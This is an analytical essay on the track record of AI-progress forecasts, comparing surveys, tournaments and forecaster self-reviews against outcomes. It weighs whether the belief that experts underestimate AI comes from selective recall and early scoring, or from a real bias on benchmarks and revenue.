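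The same analysis shows that forecasters can be overconfident without being biased toward faster or slower outcomes. Of 16 questions that asked for a number, eight came out on the faster side of the forecast and eight on the slower side. But only two of the 16 outcomes fell in the middle half of the forecasters' distribution, where about eight should have been. Some of the surprises had causes unrelated to AI. For instance, demand from bitcoin miners had driven up the price of graphics chips.

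Prieto studied a later and more careful set of forecasts, on 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money for good forecasts. By June 2023, 69 had clear outcomes. He calculated the percentile of each outcome within its forecast and tested whether the percentiles were spread evenly. Taking all the questions together, he found no evidence of bias.

Dividing the questions by subject changed this result:

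- On benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, forecasters expected too little progress.
- On computing hardware, and on the number of papers that researchers would post in various fields, they expected too much.
- On economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, they expected slightly too much, but the difference could be chance.

An even spread over the whole set can therefore come from two opposite biases that cancel out. The gap between benchmarks and the other subjects was statistically clear, except perhaps in the comparison with economics.

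Prieto doubts that some of the questions have much to do with AI. The hardware questions included the total speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines had no graphics chips. Paper counts over six months depend on conference deadlines. If these questions don't measure AI progress, the benchmark questions deserve more weight, and their results suggest that forecasters expected too little progress.

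Forecasts that expected too much were often far off. The outcome fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th percentiles. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have fallen between the two four times as often as below the 10th. Overall accuracy was also modest, since about 70% of the forecasts beat a guess that spread the probability evenly over the possible values. Forecasts for two years ahead were no worse than those for less than one year.

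Metaculus published a review of its AI forecasts in 2023, partly to answer a claim that they were close to chance. The review covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 that asked for a number or a date. It scored the number and date questions with a continuous version of the Brier score, which averages the error over every possible threshold. Lower scores are better for both kinds of question.

| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions | Numbers and dates |
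|---|---|---|
| Users' median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus's weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No information | 0.25 | 0.172 |

A score of 0.207 is better than its closeness to 0.25 suggests. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can expect a Brier score of p(1 − p) on an event with true probability p, which is 0.21 at 30% and 0.25 at 50%. In a simulation by Metaculus, a calibrated forecaster facing the same questions scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

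The review didn't test for bias, because few questions had resolved since the 2021 analysis. In a reply to readers, Metaculus said that users had been overconfident on the worst-scoring AI questions, and that its weighted forecast had made this worse by pushing the combined answer towards the extremes. Metaculus was reviewing its own product, and a reader asked for the data so that others could check the result.

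### Steinhardt's contest

The forecasts that did most to persuade people that experts underestimate AI concerned two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. MATH is a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to graduate level. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI would reach on these and two other tests by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate predictions.

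| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Resisting images altered to fool the AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU were both higher than forecast, far out in the upper tail of the forecasters' distribution. Only the result on altered images was below the forecast.

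The MATH result also depended on timing. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50% on the day of the deadline. If it had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, though forecasters would still have been surprised soon afterwards. A score taken on a single date can therefore exaggerate an error or hide it. The Hypermind website also limited how wide a range people could enter, so some results may have fallen outside ranges that forecasters would otherwise have made wider.

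Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and reported the outcome in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The best score on MATH was slightly lower than he had expected, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best score on MMLU was slightly higher, at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus was about as good. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU, where their forecast was too low.

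He also checked whether his reasoning had been right. He had listed likely sources of improvement on MATH, including larger models and better ways of getting a model to reason step by step, and most of them contributed. But he had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data. Two forecasts are a small sample, but they show that in 2022 someone who followed the field closely could make reasonable forecasts a year ahead.

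Shortly after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code reached 84.3% on MATH, compared with the official record of 69.6%. That score would not have counted even before the deadline, because the contest did not allow calculators. A looser rule would have shifted later verdicts in favour of forecasters who expected higher scores.

### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which also produced the overly cautious forecasts of hardware prices, had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The next table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI achieved.

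| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these figures are the probabilities that AI would do at least that well, the superforecasters had fast misses on three of the four questions and the experts on one. All eight probabilities are below 50%, so both groups expected too little of AI on every question.

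The four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because they had common causes. A better language model tends to raise all the scores together, and two of the four tests are about competition mathematics. Treating the results as independent therefore overstates the surprise. It gives all four a combined chance of about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 using the experts'.

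Comparing forecasters' ranges as well as their medians helps distinguish bias from overconfidence. In 2022, Steinhardt and the tournament's AI experts gave almost the same median for the 2024 MATH score, 80.7% and 80% respectively. His 95th percentile was a score of 97.5%, and theirs was 95%. In the summer of 2023, Metaculus users gave a 7% chance that the result would exceed his 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. Steinhardt and the experts expected AI to improve at about the same pace, but the experts' range was probably too narrow at the top.

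The tournament's participants erred in the opposite direction on climate technology.

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide that machines removed from the air in a year | 320,000 tonnes | 600,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |

The carbon-capture forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60. Superforecasters were too optimistic about both climate technologies but too pessimistic about AI, so a general distrust of new technology doesn't explain their AI forecasts. Climate experts were even more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technologies, and AI experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about AI. Being closer to a technology seems to have made people expect more of it, which made the experts' forecasts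 more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI and less accurate on climate.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual answers, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

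### A survey of forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly its own followers. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They differ greatly from the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed, so comparing the two groups helps show whether errors come from the subject or from the people making the forecasts.

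Epoch AI published the results below. The starting scores include OpenAI's o3 model, which the organisers added several weeks after the survey opened.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 is the level of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
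| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technological change the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

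The outcomes on RE-Bench and FrontierMath were very close to the median forecasts. Cybench and OSWorld came out about 20 and 13 percentage points above the medians, and SWE-bench Verified came out 7 points below. The table has only medians, so it can't show whether any of these forecasts was a miss, either too slow or too fast.

Respondents' reasons help to explain the errors. Many who underestimated Cybench scores thought that companies would avoid publishing high ones, because a model good at hacking would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies competed hard on the test and that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the middle of the scale. Both points were sensible, but the median forecast of 88% was higher than the 87% of problems that any model had ever solved in Epoch AI's own runs.

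The error about revenue is the most important because it concerns use rather than test scores. Part of it arose because the survey's starting figure for OpenAI was several months old. With a current figure, the three companies' combined starting revenue would have been at least $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would give at most $19.2 billion from that base. Revenue grew almost fivefold. People with unusually high expectations of AI still underestimated its revenue growth, although they overestimated public concern about it.

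Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time, and most of the error came from the weapons question. The ratings depend on the company's decisions as well as on what its models can do.

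People who expected human-level machines before 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they were no more accurate overall, and those who expected such machines later did very slightly better. Accurately forecasting next year's benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that a person's date for human-level AI is right. In the persuasion tournament, short-term accuracy was similarly uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks.

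### The expert panel and Todd's scores

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. It also surveys members of the public. Most of the panel's forecasts are still open, including its median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, but AI progress has already passed several of the short-term ones.

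The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert in its survey was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. One example is LiveCodeBench Pro, a test made of hard programming-contest problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the experts' median forecast as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 figure years early.

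In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of the longest software tasks, measured in hours of expert human work, that AI can complete at a set success rate. For an 80% success rate, the best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's year-end forecast and about 20 minutes below the experts'.

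Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and scored his own forecasts against other people's in October 2026. He had expected more of AI than most panel members did. The outcomes of two of his five forecasts fell outside the ranges he gave, and in both cases he had predicted faster progress than occurred.

| Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
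| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On track in October |
| 12% of work tasks done with AI help by 2027 | Possibly on track |
| $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 | Possibly too high, but within his range |

Todd's figure for LiveCodeBench Pro is higher than the institute's. The test's problems change over time, so the two scores may be based on different problems.

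He gives two reasons for his low forecasts. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his estimates halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he misread low scores. When scores on a test grow by a steady proportion, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise only as a gain of two points will expect the score to go from 10% to 12% and be surprised by 20%.

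Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI fits the panel's results. He notes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that it had already reached $100 billion in July. But his review covers only 18 months of rapid progress and a handful of measures. The error was also avoidable on FrontierMath, where the AI Digest's respondents forecast the score for the end of 2025 almost exactly. Months later, Todd made a forecast for the end of 2026 that was too low.

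Many of the recent cases in which AI progressed faster than forecast probably share a cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence that three had sped up relative to a steady trend from 2023 onwards. Treating reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, as a separate group fit the data best. These models brought an immediate jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A forecaster who failed to foresee this change would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and time horizons together, so these errors should not count as independent signs of bias.

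### Errors by subject

In the table below, "faster" means that outcomes came earlier or stood higher than the median forecast, and "slower" means the reverse.

| Subject | Outcome compared with forecasts | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics and exam knowledge | Mostly faster; close to the forecasts of Steinhardt and Metaculus for 2023 | Steinhardt; Forecasting Research Institute |
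| Very hard mathematics | Faster in Todd's forecasts, about right in the AI Digest survey | Todd; Epoch AI |
| Answering questions and writing simple code | Faster | Rethink Priorities; Alexander |
| Programming contests | Faster | Forecasting Research Institute; Todd |
| Fixing software problems | Slower | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity and use of a computer | Faster | Epoch AI |
| Computer games | Mostly slower | Rethink Priorities |
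| Physical tasks | Slower for laundry, slightly faster for the running race | Rethink Priorities for laundry |
| Resisting altered images | Slower | Steinhardt's contest |
| Supercomputers and numbers of papers | Slower | Prieto |
| Revenue of AI companies | Faster | Epoch AI; Todd |
| Public concern about technology | Lower than forecast | Epoch AI |
| Clean hydrogen and carbon capture | Slower | Forecasting Research Institute |

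## Does selective recall explain the belief that forecasters underestimate AI?

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, "AI capabilities have consistently surprised experts for over a decade". Complete sets of forecasts support this for some subjects and contradict it for others. People may nevertheless believe it of AI in general because of selective recall, which means judging a record from the cases that come to mind instead of from all cases. The argument runs as follows:

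1. The misses that people cite are mostly fast ones.
2. Those cases are not a fair sample of AI forecasts.
3. A fair sample shows no bias in either direction.
4. The belief therefore comes from the selection of cases, and forecasters have no real tendency to expect too little.

### The misses that people cite

*The AI Risk Spectrum* supports its claim with the 2021 forecasts for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, which were both far too low. In the same contest, the forecasts for two other tests came close to the results.

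Anyone who checks forecasts only after a surprising result will usually find that they were wrong. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) uses the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, prompting people to ask whether anyone had predicted such high demand. On those days the sales forecasts look too low, even if they are well calibrated over the whole year. AI forecasts likewise look too low to people who check them only after a breakthrough.

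Outside the field, however, people often cite forecasts that overestimated AI. Todd notes that the usual complaint about AI is that it is overhyped. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 21 statements by 13 people over the past ten years, many about self-driving cars, and treats predictions that proved too pessimistic as exceptions.

The first premise is therefore true mainly of people who already think forecasters underestimate AI. This weakens the argument, because people tend to cite cases that support what they believe, so their examples may result from the belief rather than cause it. Showing that the examples came first would require knowing which cases these people had heard of when they formed the belief.

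### Why fast misses appear first

A better reason to distrust the sample is that forecasting errors show up years sooner when an event happens earlier than forecast than when it happens later. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 100 forecasts of separate events, giving each a 10% chance of happening within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. Exactly 10 of the events then happen within 5 years, 50 within 10 and 90 within 20.

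| Years since the forecasts | Events that have happened | Fast misses | Slow misses | Open forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The forecasts are perfect, but after ten years the forecaster seems to have underestimated the pace of progress. The record contains ten fast misses and no slow ones, and none of the 50 events that have happened came later than its median date. Ten of the remaining events will take more than 20 years, but nobody can tell which ones until 20 years have passed.

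The imbalance lasts even if people keep forecasting. If they make 100 such forecasts a year for 30 years, about 25 yearly batches will be old enough to have produced all their fast misses, but only about 10 will be old enough to have produced slow ones. The record will then contain at least 250 fast misses and only about 100 slow ones.

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) demonstrated the effect with 100,000 simulated events. Even a forecaster who knew every event's exact probability seemed to give probabilities that were too low until every question's closing date had passed. This happens because a question about whether something will occur by 2030 can close early only if the answer is yes.

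Lehmann then looked at 2,018 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus that had outcomes by August 2024, 35 of which had later closing dates. Including those 35 made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent relative to the forecasts. That distortion is small, but the 35 questions were less than 2% of the set. The distortion could be much larger in a collection of long-range AI forecasts, most of which have not come due. Metaculus corrects for the effect in its public track record.

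### Forecasts for December, scored in October

Todd published his review on 24 October 2026, ten weeks before many of the forecasts in it came due. The record score on a test can only rise, so once it passes the top of a forecaster's range for the end of the year, that forecast is certain to be too low. A score below the range in October may still catch up, so nobody can count that forecast as too high before January.

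Suppose a panel forecasts 40 record scores and its medians are calibrated. About 20 of the scores will end the year above the panel's median, and perhaps 15 of those will already have passed it by October. A review in October would then find 15 forecasts that were too low and none that were clearly too high.

The effect on Todd's own record is small. He joined the forecasting panel in August 2025, so about 86% of the period covered by his earliest year-end forecasts had passed. AI had also beaten his figures for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro a full year early. Waiting until January can't undo those two fast misses and could only add a slow miss among his other three forecasts. If his ranges ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile, a calibrated forecaster would have two or more fast misses in five forecasts about 8% of the time. His record is therefore modest evidence of bias, and the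 two misses probably have a common cause.

Early scoring matters more for Todd's forecast about famous open problems in mathematics. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving one, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by December 2027. OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 appears to have settled the question early, but only a success could have settled it before the deadline. Someone who made 14 independent 7% forecasts with the same deadline should expect about one success, and nobody could count the other 13 as failures until 2028.

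Some people judge a forecast even before the predicted event has happened. Astral Codex Ten writes that Cotra's forecast, which centred on AGI in the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible". This may be right, but it compares her forecast with newer forecasts rather than with an outcome.

### Two corrections for the scoring date

One correction is to compare the number of events so far with the number the forecasts implied. In the example of 100 forecasts, ten fast misses after ten years are what the forecaster predicted. If the events were independent, seventeen or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so a count that high would suggest that the forecaster expected too little. The same comparison can reveal the opposite bias before there are any slow misses. If only 30 events had happened after ten years instead of the expected 50, the forecaster had expected too much.

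This method needs forecasts that give probabilities for several dates. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chance of large earthquakes in California over the following 30 years, but not for each year. Lehmann points out that the forecast therefore can't be properly scored until 2038, unless one assumes a constant yearly risk. He recommends collecting a probability for every year from the start.

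The 2016 AI Impacts survey passes this test, since respondents expected AI to achieve about nine tasks and it achieved ten. The 2022 survey does worse, but by less than it first appears. AI had achieved three of Alexander's nine early tasks by the end of 2021, before the survey went out, so those three don't show that respondents underestimated future progress.

That leaves 29 tasks, at least five of which were achieved before their 10% dates. If the forecasts were calibrated, we would expect about three by those dates, and the chance of five or more would be about 16% if the tasks were independent. The true surprise was larger, because Alexander was writing only about a year after the survey, when many of the 10% dates probably hadn't arrived. But ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the tasks. Some evidence of bias remains after this correction, but it amounts to little more than one large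 surprise.

The other correction is to use only questions with a fixed closing date, and to wait until that date before judging the forecasts. For a question about the best score on 31 December 2025, overestimates and underestimates both become clear on the same day. The questions must be selected by closing date rather than by how long the event took. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) explains that sorting forecasts by the time until the event puts surprisingly early events in one group and surprisingly late ones in another, so neither group looks calibrated even if the forecaster is.

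The AI Digest's survey meets this condition, because all its questions closed at the end of 2025. Five of its seven numerical outcomes were above the median forecast and two were below. Seven coin tosses would give at least five heads 23% of the time, so the direction of the errors alone is weak evidence of bias.

### Which questions, and which forecasters

A fixed closing date doesn't make up for questions that cover only part of AI. None of the four groups of questions in Prieto's tournament covers physical work, and none of the AI Digest's questions about 2025 concerned robots. If outcomes came faster than the median forecast on 70% of benchmark questions but only 30% of questions about physical tasks, then 66% of outcomes would be faster than forecast in a set with nine benchmark questions for every physical one, compared with 50% in an evenly divided set.

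Benchmarks also make underestimates of progress look larger than overestimates. The record on MATH was about 7% when forecasters predicted 12.7% for 2022. Since a record can't fall, that forecast could have been at most 6 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. It was 38 points too low. Measuring each outcome by its percentile in the forecast avoids this problem, but people who cite the MATH result usually give the scores instead.

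Benchmark results are not independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on the AI Digest's five tests are closely correlated, perhaps because all five reflect the same general ability. So a list of ten recent fast misses may contain only two or three separate surprises.

The result also depends on who is forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers know the subject but are not trained forecasters, that the reverse is true of superforecasters, and that there is no empirical basis for deciding whose views should count for more. In the persuasion tournament, superforecasters expected less of AI than the AI experts did. Among the AI Digest's respondents, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and the group's median forecasts were close to the outcome on most benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the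 two groups answered different questions in different years, but it suggests that people who follow AI closely are less prone to underestimating it.

### Reasons that people remember slow misses

Other kinds of selection favour forecasts that prove too early. A company that wants investors or staff has a reason to announce an early date, and newspapers have a reason to report it. People who think a technology is far off may never give a date, so collections of public predictions tend to leave them out.

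AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes a similar effect among researchers. People who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it, and people who work on it make most of the recorded predictions. Of 41 statements since 2000 in the MIRI dataset of public predictions, 29 came from AI or AGI researchers. AI Impacts estimates that this bias makes such collections too optimistic by on the order of decades.

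Lists of yes-or-no predictions can also hide progress that was faster than expected. A prediction that something will happen within a year counts as a success even if it happens after a month, and fails only if progress is too slow. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 it has graded, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. The 23 failures don't prove that the forecasters expected too much, because the predictions had no probabilities attached. Someone who was about 57% sure of each one would be well calibrated, if a partial success counts as half.

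The direction of the selection bias therefore depends on the source. Public statements by companies and AI researchers contain too many early dates, so a reader who relies on them will mostly see cases where AI progressed more slowly than predicted. Long-range questions on forecasting websites settle early only if the event happens, so the early results there mostly come from cases where progress was faster than predicted.

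### Research on memory

Four experiments in *Effect of Temporal Focus on the Recall of Expectancy-Consistent and Expectancy-Inconsistent Information* (Madey and Gilovich, 1993) give some support to the idea that people forget cases that contradict their expectations. When an expectation had no particular date, people were better at remembering events that fitted it than events that didn't. The belief that AI will keep surprising people has no particular date, since a breakthrough in any year confirms it and a quiet year doesn't refute it. But the belief that AI is overhyped has no date either, so the same effect should strengthen both beliefs.

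In 2022 Sklenar, Urban Levy and Leshikar noted that the limited earlier research had also found better memory for outcomes that matched people's predictions. But there is also evidence that people remember surprising outcomes, which would make forecasts that were too fast or too slow more memorable than accurate ones.

A related effect, hindsight bias, makes people remember their earlier judgements as closer to the outcome than they were. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* gives the example of someone who guesses that people use 30 muscles to talk and then learns that the answer is 72. That person is likely to give a number above 30 when later asked for the original guess.

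People can be confident in their memories and still show hindsight bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants at a follow-up gave a scenario's true outcome a 43% probability if the scenario seemed new to them. Their estimates were 11 percentage points higher if they knew the scenario, and 25 points higher if they said they remembered their earlier answers exactly. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* found a similar distortion in 399 people's memories of how confident they had been before a task, and training did not significantly reduce it.

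Hindsight bias should make people forget how much AI progress surprised them. A researcher who had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 might, after it happened in 2025, remember having expected it in 2027. This would weaken the belief that forecasters underestimate AI, at least when people think of their own forecasts. Other people's published forecasts don't change, so those errors may look larger by comparison.

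Hindsight can also make events seem less predictable. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their expectations as about 7 points closer to the outcome than they had been, yet rated the outcome about 13 points less foreseeable than they had before it happened. If people respond to AI news the same way, a breakthrough may seem less predictable afterwards than it was.

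None of these experiments concerned AI forecasts, and their results are mixed. Selective recall therefore explains the belief less well than the scoring date does. Someone who remembered and counted every settled forecast would still find too many cases where AI advanced faster than predicted.

### How much of the bias is real

Much of the evidence for the third premise, that a fair sample shows no bias, comes from older forecasts. Besides the 2016 survey and his main set of 69 questions, Prieto examined 34 questions that Metaculus posted in late 2019 and early 2020, and again found no bias.

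These results can't rule out a moderate bias. If 60% of outcomes were on the faster side of the median in the long run, a simple count over 69 questions would detect the bias only about a third of the time. The overall result also hides the opposite biases that Prieto found on benchmarks and hardware. He notes that most of his forecasts came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They are therefore poor evidence about forecasts of more recent software.

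The best evidence of a real bias in forecasts about recent software comes from questions with fixed closing dates, because the choice of scoring date can't explain those errors. Steinhardt's contest for 2022, the persuasion tournament and the AI Digest's survey for 2025 had different forecasters and deadlines, but in each the largest error about a software benchmark was an underestimate.

The persuasion tournament shows how much of the surprise remains after each correction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* includes four AI results: the Olympiad gold medal and scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The medal doesn't belong in a fair count because forecasters had to name the year in which AI would win it, so the question would still be open if AI had not yet succeeded. The table gives the combined chance of the results,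 calculated from the probabilities the institute reports.

| Results counted | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| All four, if independent | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 500 |
| The three test scores, if independent | 1 in 740 | 1 in 43 |
| The three test scores, if one cause produced them all | 1 in 14 | 1 in 5 |

In the last row, a surprise on one test guarantees a surprise on the others, so the combined chance equals the chance of the least likely score. The right figure lies between the last two rows. The superforecasters probably underestimated AI, but the experts' results could be bad luck.

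The underestimate of revenue holds up best after the corrections. The AI Digest's question had a fixed closing date and concerned revenue rather than a test, and its respondents expected rapid progress. Their median forecast was still only about half the actual revenue, and the survey's outdated starting figure explains only part of the gap.

The bias doesn't extend to everything people forecast about AI. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and they were right. Forecasters can also learn from their errors. Todd writes that by the end of 2025 he had corrected the two mistakes behind his low forecasts, and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

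Selective recall therefore explains only part of the belief that forecasters underestimate AI. Scoring forecasts early and choosing a narrow set of questions can explain why people think AI has surprised experts consistently and in every respect. But these biases don't undermine the narrower claim that many forecasters between 2021 and 2025 underestimated how well language models would do on tests and how much revenue the companies selling them would earn.

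Forecasts of AGI have no outcomes yet, so there is no track record behind some people's conclusion that they must also be too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that someone who is well calibrated about next year's test scores may be poorly calibrated about an event as distant and loosely defined as AGI. Likewise, a bias found in forecasts of those scores may not carry over to forecasts of AGI.
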